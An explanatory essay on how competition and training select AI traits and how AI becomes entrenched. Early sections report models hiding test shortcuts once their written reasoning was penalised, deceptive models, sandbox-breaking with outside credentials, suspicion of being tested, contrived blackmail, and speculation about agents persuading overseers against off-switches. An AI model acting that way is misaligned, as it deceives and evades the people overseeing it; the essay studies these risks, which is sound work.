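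The two results are consistent if AI persuades by giving people many arguments on a subject they have chosen to discuss. In that case, competition will favour persuasive AI mainly where persuasion is the product, as in sales and fundraising, because buyers can measure it and want more. A company that tried to shift its users' politics without their noticing would achieve little. This is only modest reassurance about AI systems that might persuade their owners not to switch them off, because they would be discussing the subject openly.

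### When a trait disappears from view

People can only select against a bad trait when they see it, so the trait may survive in a form that they don't see. When the United States required cars to pass emissions tests, Volkswagen installed software that recognised a test and made the engine run more cleanly until it was over. Hendrycks also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people hold back when punishment is likely.

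Google found something similar when training a model. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people see when a model is about to take a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without making it work. In a small training run, separate from any model Google released, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

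Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

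Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty is why it stopped mentioning them in the other run.

This can happen without the model deciding to hide anything. Some of its attempts took a shortcut and mentioned it, while others took a shortcut without mentioning it. The penalty lowered the scores of only the attempts that mentioned the shortcut, so those that didn't had more influence on the next version of the model. If developers detect deception by reading what a model writes, retraining may therefore remove the written signs of deception without removing the deception itself. This qualifies Boudry's argument that deception lowers fitness because developers retrain deceptive models.

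Removing bad examples from the training data can fail for a related reason. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini model had inherited from an older "teacher" model whose answers it learned from, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in one highly contrived test. Removing the answers that showed a trait often did surprisingly little to reduce it. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the teacher's answers didn't help, but replacing them with another model's answers removed both the blackmail and the confusion. The traits evidently also passed through the teacher's other answers, including ones that looked harmless. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of those answers carried them.

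### Why a developer might cut safety

Selection acts on developers as well as on their products. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives a simple model of a race to build a transformative AI system. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

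A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a competitor's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the leading team is ahead by Δ in capability and that both teams know it. The team behind can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e) × s to it. It can also overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. Overtaking is more attractive whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader has to match each cut to stay in front, so if both teams start from full safety, the cuts continue until:

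**the leader's safety = Δ / e** (or 1, if that is smaller)

For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the team behind gets 0.5 by conceding to a leader that takes every precaution and almost 0.7 by overtaking it, so it cuts its safety. Once the leader has cut its own safety to 0.6 in response, the team behind gets 0.3 either way and stops cutting. The winner's AI then has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, though both teams would have preferred the leader to win with full safety.

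| Lead | Risk if enmity is 0.25 | Risk if enmity is 0.5 | Risk if enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A race is most dangerous when the teams are enemies and closely matched. Adding teams increases the danger because it tends to narrow the gap between the best two. If capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap is 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five. Armstrong et al. were surprised to find that risk also increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that can't tell how far ahead its competitors are doesn't know how much safety it would have to give up to win.

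The teams in that model reason their way to a bad outcome, but selection can produce one without such reasoning. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues model a population of teams that copy whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe teams work faster by a factor of v but have a probability p of losing everything, through an accident or because somebody finds them out. When the prize for finishing first is large enough to outweigh ordinary earnings, two thresholds matter:

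- If p is above 1 − 1/v, the teams would earn more if all of them were safe.
- Only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v) does safety do better in an evenly mixed population.

If cutting safety makes a team 50% faster but carries a 33% to 78% chance of losing everything, unsafe teams tend to take over even though this leaves the teams themselves worse off. The range is so wide because a safe team gets nothing when it competes against an unsafe one. Below 33%, the teams do better if they are all unsafe, but this calculation leaves out any harm to the public.

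Both models assume that precautions only slow developers down. This is reasonable for a race to a single decisive breakthrough, but less so when companies sell a new AI system every few months, because an unsafe system can lose customers, attract lawsuits or break the company's own computers. An AI system may also have to be controllable to be useful. Real companies also don't know p, so they can convince themselves that it is low.

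### Commitments that depend on competitors

Companies' safety policies suggest that they take competitive pressure to weaken safeguards seriously. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but two companies can't both keep a promise to be slightly safer than the other.

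Anthropic originally promised to pause training if it could not make a more capable model safe enough. In February 2026, it replaced this promise with a weaker one. TIME reported that the company would delay development if its leaders believed it was ahead in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is close to what the race model predicts, since only a team with a comfortable lead can be careful without risking its lead. Anthropic's leaders argued that stopping while less careful competitors carried on would not make anyone safer, which may well be right but is an argument any company in a race can make.

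A dispute in the same month showed how a customer can directly select for weaker side-constraints. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading model to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

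OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. One supplier's strict limits might have held if the Pentagon had had no alternative, but a competitor was ready to take over. Hendrycks describes this kind of selection, which required no action by either AI system.

OpenAI, however, said that its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Part of the dispute was over whether the supplier or the state should set the limits, and people can believe that elected governments should decide this without wanting more dangerous AI. That weekend, Claude also became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, apparently because many people approved of Anthropic's refusal. But these users have no influence over what the Pentagon runs on its classified networks, so their approval doesn't cancel out the Pentagon's demand.

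### Selection for safety

Developers do reject models that behave badly. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

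OpenAI's decision to withhold the model shows that it considered more than speed. The decision came two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A model that goes beyond its authorised tasks endangers both OpenAI and the customers who run it, so competition should discourage this trait. The decision is weaker evidence about traits whose harms fall on outsiders.

Anthropic has reported a large improvement in a similar trait. Its researchers put models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to limit what a program can reach, and recorded how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). This drop of more than 90% between two versions is much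 faster than ordinary selection among products would achieve. Boudry and Friederich would presumably attribute it to developers deliberately selecting for the trait, as breeders do.

Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that an early version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one of the institute's own tests, so only about one case in 25 could show how the model behaves when the thought does not arise. The improvement may be entirely genuine, but after Google's experience with the silent shortcuts, a lower score from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence than the same score from one that doesn't.

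Developers can also reward good traits directly instead of waiting to penalise bad ones. OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to make a model more truthful, more open about its own thinking and more willing to accept correction, and found that it also improved on a range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the work with their own data because OpenAI had not published its training details. They got the same main results on one open model, which also became better at resisting prompts meant to give it a harmful persona. The effects on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough and that newer models had less room for improvement.

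Training a model for high scores does not always make it care about scores. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for *reward-seeking*, in which a model learns to care about pleasing whatever grades it instead of doing the task as intended. They gave a model documents about what its grader liked and what some other authority liked, such as its users or the law, and tracked whose preferences it followed as training progressed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried this on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find reward-seeking. One failed replication on one model can't settle how common reward-seeking is, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning automatically produces it.

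## Why AI becomes costly to remove

An organisation that finds a harmful trait in its AI can switch to a better system or stop using AI for the job. Stopping usually gets harder the longer the organisation has relied on AI. Part of the difficulty is losing something useful, as when a household gives up its refrigerator. The rest is getting back to where the organisation would have been if it had never adopted AI, and this part is what makes AI entrenched.

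Suppose the insurer in the earlier example receives 2,000 claims a day, and ten clerks each check 200 of the AI's decisions. When clerks settled claims entirely by hand, each handled 20 a day, so the insurer needed 100 clerks.

### Systems rebuilt around AI

When an insurer installs AI, whatever connects to it changes too. Garages start sending invoices in a format the AI can read, the payment software waits for the AI's approval, and nobody updates the old manual for clerks. To remove the AI, the insurer has to change the payment software again, update the manual, and persuade the garages to change their invoices.

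People who use chatbots make similar investments on a smaller scale. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, and many protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes users who had learned the model's quirks and built their working routines around it. One called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Software companies that withdraw a component are supposed to warn the developers who use it and point them to a replacement. But *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) argues that a newer model isn't necessarily a replacement for people whose habits fit the old one.

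Rebuilding is probably the easiest of the removal costs to reduce in advance. The insurer can keep its records in a format that people and ordinary software can also read, and could use the AI to write the software that will replace the AI.

### Staff and skills lost

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken professional skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The clinics were in a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so their doctors still worked without it on some days.

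*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

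On days with the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, about three percentage points higher than on days without it. That was also about three points lower than the same group of doctors had achieved before they had any AI, although this second gap could be chance. If the decline is real, part of the AI's apparent benefit comes from doctors doing worse without it.

The decline may have other causes. The clinics carried out almost twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, freeing them to take more patients from the waiting list. The doctors may have been more hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.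 *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study, describes that study's results as a reassuring sign that doctors who work with such systems learn from them.

Budzyń and colleagues also say that the skills of doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much within a few months. They use this to rule out other trends over time, but it also makes it doubtful that the doctors had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. It seems more likely that they paid less attention on the days without AI, and their attention might recover quickly if the AI were permanently removed.

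Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a code library they had never used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group that had used AI scored about four points lower and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to check an AI's work.

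The programmers' quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used AI. Four of them just had it write the code, and they finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors, and they took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

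In other experiments, too, how well people performed without AI depended on how they had used it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several, including one by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised people's later unaided test scores. The gains were mostly among people who had asked it to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

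AI can therefore teach people as well as make them dependent, but companies that adopt it to save labour have little reason to use it in the slower way that teaches. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI finished their programming tasks in 16 minutes on average, while those without it took 24. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI users could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others. Recalling a line is a crude test of understanding, but someone who can't remember any of the code will probably find it hard to maintain.

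Losing staff can make AI even harder to remove than losing skills does. Suppose a court orders the insurer to stop using AI. Its ten clerks can settle 200 claims a day by hand, a tenth of what comes in. The insurer hires ten more clerks every week, and each needs 13 weeks of training. The clerks can't keep up with new claims until after 21 weeks, and by then 153,000 older claims are waiting, about 15 weeks' work for all 100 clerks. This assumes that the original ten still know how to settle a claim and that somebody else has time to train the recruits.

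### Work too fast or complex to take back

If AI works faster than any person can, an organisation can't replace it with people and keep the same service. Suppose a bank uses AI to check 1,000 card payments a second for fraud, and a person would need 30 seconds for each. The bank would need 30,000 people working at all times, and customers would still have to wait half a minute at the till. It could use simpler rules instead, but it would then miss more fraud or wrongly refuse more payments.

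Complexity also makes AI harder to remove. If AI has adjusted an insurer's prices every night for five years, the staff may have a record of every change but not know the reason for most of them. They could go back to the prices of five years ago, but would struggle to work out what to charge now.

Hendrycks expects some especially capable AI agents to deliberately make themselves harder to remove. They would embed themselves in power grids, financial systems and people's private lives, and persuade their overseers that an accessible off-switch is a needless liability. An AI system can become just as embedded without any such effort, because managers connect a useful system to more and more of their work.

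### Attachment and the retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the protest. About 13% described depending on the model for work and 27% described emotional attachment to it, and some described both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they help explain why people protested but can't show how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's users.

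In January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). This figure probably understates how many people preferred the model, because only paying users could choose it. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, and several wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI mentioned the model (Small, 2026). This time OpenAI went ahead and retired it on 13 February.

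The protest delayed GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT by 190 days. OpenAI also used the feedback to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and to let users adjust how warm the models were, so users' attachment to GPT-4o helped one of its traits spread to its successors. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern.

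OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o shows that a determined company can withdraw a chatbot its users are attached to, at least when it can offer them another. Taking AI companions away altogether would be harder, particularly if they had enough users to matter in an election. Lai describes research by Banks on the shutdown of the companion app Soulmate, after which some users mourned their companion as if it had died and others tried to recreate it on another service. A government ban on all such apps would leave users with no other service to move to.

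People who use AI as a friend tend to be lonelier, but this is only a correlation. Loneliness may lead people to use AI, using AI may make them lonelier, or something else may cause both. Removing AI companions would therefore not necessarily make their users less lonely.

### The cost of withdrawing alone

After the insurer has rehired its clerks, it still has to compete with insurers that use AI. If a clerk costs $400 a day, the 90 extra clerks add $9 million a year to its wage bill. Its competitors don't have this expense and can offer lower premiums. If all insurers gave up AI together, each would still pay the wages, but none would lose customers to the others.

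Individual workers feel the same pressure. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent chatbot users in South Korea to go without chatbots for four working days. One said he used to think using them was cheating, but now thought "you're the only one losing out if you don't."

An insurer can make AI easier to remove by keeping records and skilled staff, but it can't do much about the disadvantage of competing with insurers that still use AI. Only a rule that also binds its competitors would remove that disadvantage. Countries have occasionally used treaties to give up a technology together.

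### What interruptions reveal

When an AI service fails, people find out how much they depend on it. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once (Walker, *Widespread AI outage underway*, 2026). A routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT for about half an hour, and some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours (Xinhua, *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages*, 2026). Claude's main disruption lasted almost three hours.

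Serious disruptions to AI services seem to be getting more frequent. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) counts days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. Four major AI apps together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, so most of the increase probably reflects one fast-growing service's difficulties. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* warns that even a short interruption can spread from one team to others and to customers.

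Kreitmeir and Raschky made the earliest measurement of how losing access to AI affects work by studying software developers in Italy, which blocked ChatGPT for several weeks in 2023. As *Beyond Code* (2025) reports, they found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of the developers' work, and less experienced developers improved. However, ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time, so these developers still had their old habits.

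The ten people in the Korean study found it harder to work without AI. They postponed tasks or gave them up, accepted lower standards in their writing, and underestimated how long work would take. One had to adjust her schedule or work overtime. But some found that colleagues helped them more than a chatbot would have, and participants understood their own work better. Oh et al. recruited heavy users, six of them students, so the study probably overstates the difficulty for most workers. It may, however, understate the difficulty of some tasks, since one participant said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week.

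We can't tell from interruptions of three hours or four days how disruptive it would be to remove AI permanently. During a short interruption, people can put off difficult work until the AI comes back, which limits the disruption. But an organisation that gave up AI for good would have time to hire staff and relearn old methods.

When one chatbot fails, most people try another. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* quotes an observer saying that users moved between ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini "with minimal friction". One of the Korean participants preferred switching from ChatGPT to Grok to asking another person. The Pentagon also planned to replace Anthropic's models within six months while continuing to use AI. Easy switching gives suppliers a reason to keep prices low and service good, but it doesn't preserve anyone's ability to work without AI.

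Having several suppliers is also less of a safeguard if they can fail together. Nobody has confirmed a common cause for the September outages, but SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to "compute partners" affected by a failure at its Memphis computing centre, so that failure affected other companies too. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* suggests that people and programs switching away from one service may have added to the load on the others.

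### Arthur's model of increasing returns

Existing users keep AI because it is difficult or expensive to remove. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how past adoption can also determine which technology new users choose.

Suppose organisations choose one after another between human-run work and AI. Some value human-run work at 10 and AI at 8, while the rest value AI at 10 and human-run work at 8. Each organisation that chooses an option adds 0.1 to that option's value for everyone who chooses later. AI becomes more valuable as more organisations choose it because suppliers have more money to improve it and other companies write software for it. Human-run work also becomes more valuable as more organisations choose it, because more colleges teach it and more experienced people are available to hire.

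When AI is 20 adopters ahead, its popularity is worth 2 extra points, so even organisations that prefer human-run work find the two options equally good. Once the lead passes 20, everyone chooses AI and the lead can only grow. A government that wanted to win back the organisations that prefer human-run work would have to pay each of them more than:

**0.1 × AI's lead − 2**

Organisations that prefer AI would need 4 points more than that.

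| AI's lead | Subsidy for those that prefer human-run work | Subsidy for those that prefer AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none needed | more than 2 |
| 30 | more than 1 | more than 5 |
| 100 | more than 8 | more than 12 |
| 200 | more than 18 | more than 22 |

Luck can decide which option wins. Suppose organisations that prefer AI and those that prefer the alternative are equally common and choose in random order. The lead then moves up and down at random until one option wins by getting 21 adopters ahead, which takes 441 adopters on average. Each option wins half the time, but if AI starts with a lead of ten, its chance of winning rises to 74%. If AI starts level but 55% of organisations prefer it, it wins more than 98% of the time, and when it does, the other 45% end up choosing it too.

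These results depend on there being no limit to the value an option can gain from popularity. If popularity could add at most 1.5 points, it could never make up for a difference of 2, and both options would survive. In the model, organisations also choose once and never reconsider.

In the model, human-run work loses no value when AI pulls ahead, which is too optimistic. In reality, colleges close courses that few people take, and experienced staff retire. Klarna could recruit human agents again in 2025 partly because call centres still employed nearly as many people as ever.

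### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments would ideally intervene early, but that is also when they know least about what AI will do. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a new technology but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Evidence about AI's effect on skill can take years to appear, as it did for the Polish clinics. They introduced AI in late 2021, and the data that suggested a loss of skill covered only the period to March 2022. The study was published in August 2025, more than three years later, and couldn't establish whether AI was the cause. A regulator who waited for a conclusive answer would have to wait even longer, while more clinics bought similar systems.

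Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out badly, and keeping alternatives available. He didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. For the insurer, keeping alternatives available would mean continuing to train some clerks to settle claims by hand. Competition makes that difficult, because the training costs money every year and may never prove useful.

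### Is harmful lock-in rare?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think people are too quick to see harmful lock-in. The standard example is the claim that August Dvorak designed a much faster keyboard layout than QWERTY, but QWERTY survived only because typists had already learned it. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) showed that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. Dvorak seems to have been involved in the best-known trial in its favour, and a government test in 1956 found that retraining typists on his layout was no better than giving them more practice on QWERTY.

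They also argue more generally that if an alternative is much better than what people use, somebody can profit by helping them switch. For example, its owner can give early users a discount and recover the money once the product is popular. Lock-in to a worse product should therefore last only when switching would cost more than it gains, in which case it is better not to switch.

A high removal cost does not prove that adopting a technology was a mistake. Giving up electricity would be extremely expensive for a hospital, but that doesn't mean the hospital should never have been connected. Arthur's example doesn't show that AI is the worse option either. If organisations that prefer AI and those that prefer human-run work are equally common, locking in human-run work would disappoint as many of them as locking in AI.

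The argument about profit applies less well to human-run work, because nobody owns it. A company that paid insurers to keep their clerks could not collect the benefit later, since any competitor could hire the same clerks. Trade unions and professional bodies have some reason to subsidise human-run work, but they can rarely afford to do so on a large scale. Governments can afford it, but they would need to recognise the problem early enough.

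The argument also counts only the costs and benefits to those who choose the AI, so it leaves out policyholders whose claims the AI wrongly refuses. Liebowitz and Margolis would probably call this an ordinary case of one person harming another, to be remedied by liability or regulation. But removal costs still matter, because a regulator will find it much harder to ban a system that insurers can't work without.

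### Measuring entrenchment

The most useful measure of entrenchment is the time and money needed to restore a service without AI. An organisation can estimate this by switching the AI off on a planned day and recording how much work staff complete and how many mistakes they make. The Polish clinics' days without AI served as a test of this kind. They were informative only because the clinics also had records from before they adopted AI, which many organisations will never have collected.

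A one-day test can't show how long recruitment and training would take, so the organisation has to calculate that separately. The table below does this for the insurer, again assuming that it can hire ten clerks a week. It compares the original case with two ways of preparing. In one, the insurer keeps 40 clerks instead of ten who can settle claims by hand. In the other, it keeps its manual and training course up to date, so recruits need four weeks of training instead of 13.

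| | No preparation | 40 clerks kept | Shorter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims settled on the first day | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Time until clerks keep up with new claims | 21 weeks | 18 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Claims waiting by then | 153,000 | 93,000 | 72,000 |
| Extra wages each year while using AI | none | $3 million | none |

The extra clerks help most in the first few days, when they let the insurer handle at least the urgent claims. Over the whole period, shorter training leaves a smaller backlog and probably costs far less, but someone has to keep the manual accurate for a process the company no longer uses. A hospital would care more about the first day, while a tax office might care more about the backlog.

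The insurer should separately measure how long it would take to change AI suppliers. Switching might take a weekend, so a regulator who saw only that figure would badly underestimate how much the insurer depends on AI.

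## How economies and states come to depend on AI instead of people

When one insurer replaces its clerks with AI, the clerks can look for other jobs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ask what would happen to people's influence if most employers, publishers and government departments replaced people with AI. They argue that people keep large institutions working in their interests both explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because companies and governments can't function without workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. This dependence gives even a dictator who doesn't care about the public a reason to keep most people fed.

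Nobody has to do anything to exercise implicit control, so people could lose it without noticing and without any change in the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both kinds of control and fear the loss could become effectively irreversible.

### The economy

Most people influence the economy by working and by spending their wages. Employers have to offer pay and conditions that workers will accept, and companies make what wage earners want to buy. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their bargaining power as workers. They also have less to spend, so they lose some of their influence as customers.

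Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and the other 40% goes to owners of capital, such as land and shares. The richest tenth of the population earns 30% of the wages and owns 80% of the capital, so it gets half of all income. If AI reduces the share of wages to 10%, the richest tenth gets 75%. If AI also doubles the country's total income, everyone else has as much to spend on average as before, but their share of the total falls from half to a quarter. Companies then have much less reason to make what these people want.

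All the income in this example still goes to people. AI systems could gain influence over it if the owners, while nominally in charge, let them decide what to buy, whom to hire and where to invest.

### Culture

In the past, a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them. A group that stopped farming or raising children would eventually have nobody left to pass on its customs. Cultures have had to keep people alive and productive because they depended on their work, but that constraint would disappear if AI did the work. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson criticises much of the argument for gradual disempowerment but considers this one of its best points.

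AI can also replace people as makers of culture by writing news, songs and a growing share of everyday conversation. Davidson expects people to keep control as the audience, since they will still choose what to read and watch. Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what people want. He pointed to anonymous accounts that influence right-wing debate in the United States and are run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money. These accounts are a good example of influence without wealth, though they still depend on what American readers choose to share.

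In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people were losing influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Some users asked for the exact words of messages to a romantic partner, apparently sent them, and came back for the next one. A few later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

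Severe cases were rare. About 0.076% of conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, though that would still be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted distorted beliefs. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software.

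Users rated the riskier conversations more favorably than average, so a developer that trained on those ratings could make the problem worse, as OpenAI did with flattery in GPT-4o. Between late 2024 and late 2025, risky conversations also became a larger share of those that users rated. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the mix of people submitting ratings may have changed.

These figures describe individuals in single conversations, while the larger argument is about whether institutions still need people. Sharma and colleagues connect the two by suggesting that people who work with AI will probably compete with people who don't before AI competes with people directly. If those who use AI win, and let it make many of their judgements, economically important work may reflect human values less, even though a person's name is still on it.

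### The state

A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and they can refuse. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to all men over 21 and to many women, during a war in which it needed millions of soldiers and munitions workers. A government with autonomous weapons, automated offices and a few very profitable companies to tax would have less to fear if people refused. They could still vote, but they could no longer back up their votes by going on strike or disobeying orders. Politicians might also come to rely on AI's advice about which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing laws mean.

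Kulveit uses the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, to illustrate how formal power can become empty. Its predecessors go back to about the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he no longer decides what they collect or how it is spent. A commenter on Davidson's essay objected that British kings hardly lost their power gradually. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later kings gave way more peacefully with those examples in mind. If the history of kings is the right guide, AI would take power through force or the threat of it, which is much closer to the conventional fear of a takeover.

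### How one loss leads to another

Suppose a country has 200,000 lorry drivers who each earn $50,000 a year and pay a fifth of it in tax, so the state collects $2 billion a year from them. If they strike, shops run out of food within days, so ministers listen to their union.

Twelve freight companies then replace the drivers with self-driving lorries and save $6 billion a year after paying for the AI. The government taxes this extra profit at 25% and gets $1.5 billion. This is less than it collected before, and it now comes from twelve companies that pay an average of $125 million each and could threaten to move abroad. The minister now meets with these companies instead of the union.

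If the companies spend 1% of their savings on publicity, they have $60 million a year for AI-written stories about people killed by tired drivers. Many of the stories may be true. The union has lost its members' fees and can't afford to respond, and children grow up thinking human driving is reckless. Voters then support a law that bans human drivers from motorways at night. The law increases the companies' savings and makes it harder to return to human drivers.

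Losing wages has weakened the drivers politically and culturally, which has in turn worsened their economic position. However, food is cheaper and fewer people die on the roads. The cycle is weak when AI replaces only one occupation, because most drivers can find other work and other workers can still strike. It would be much stronger if AI could replace most occupations within a few years.

Davidson asks why the three domains wouldn't reinforce one another in people's favour, since people start with the money, the votes and the audience. One of Kulveit's co-authors answers that the feedback could easily go either way. Neither says how large the first loss would have to be to become self-reinforcing.

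### Money and national security

Institutions can gain reasons to protect AI long before they stop needing people. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter, so Anthropic must expect to grow several times larger.

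The companies that will supply Anthropic's chips, buildings and electricity, and the banks that lend to them, have a stake in Anthropic's growth. If a government restricted AI enough to prevent that growth, they would lose money too, so they would probably lobby against the restriction. Local governments can also have a financial interest in AI. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, gets a large part of its tax revenue from them. These interests are strong but can weaken, since suppliers can renegotiate contracts and the chips can be used for other customers.

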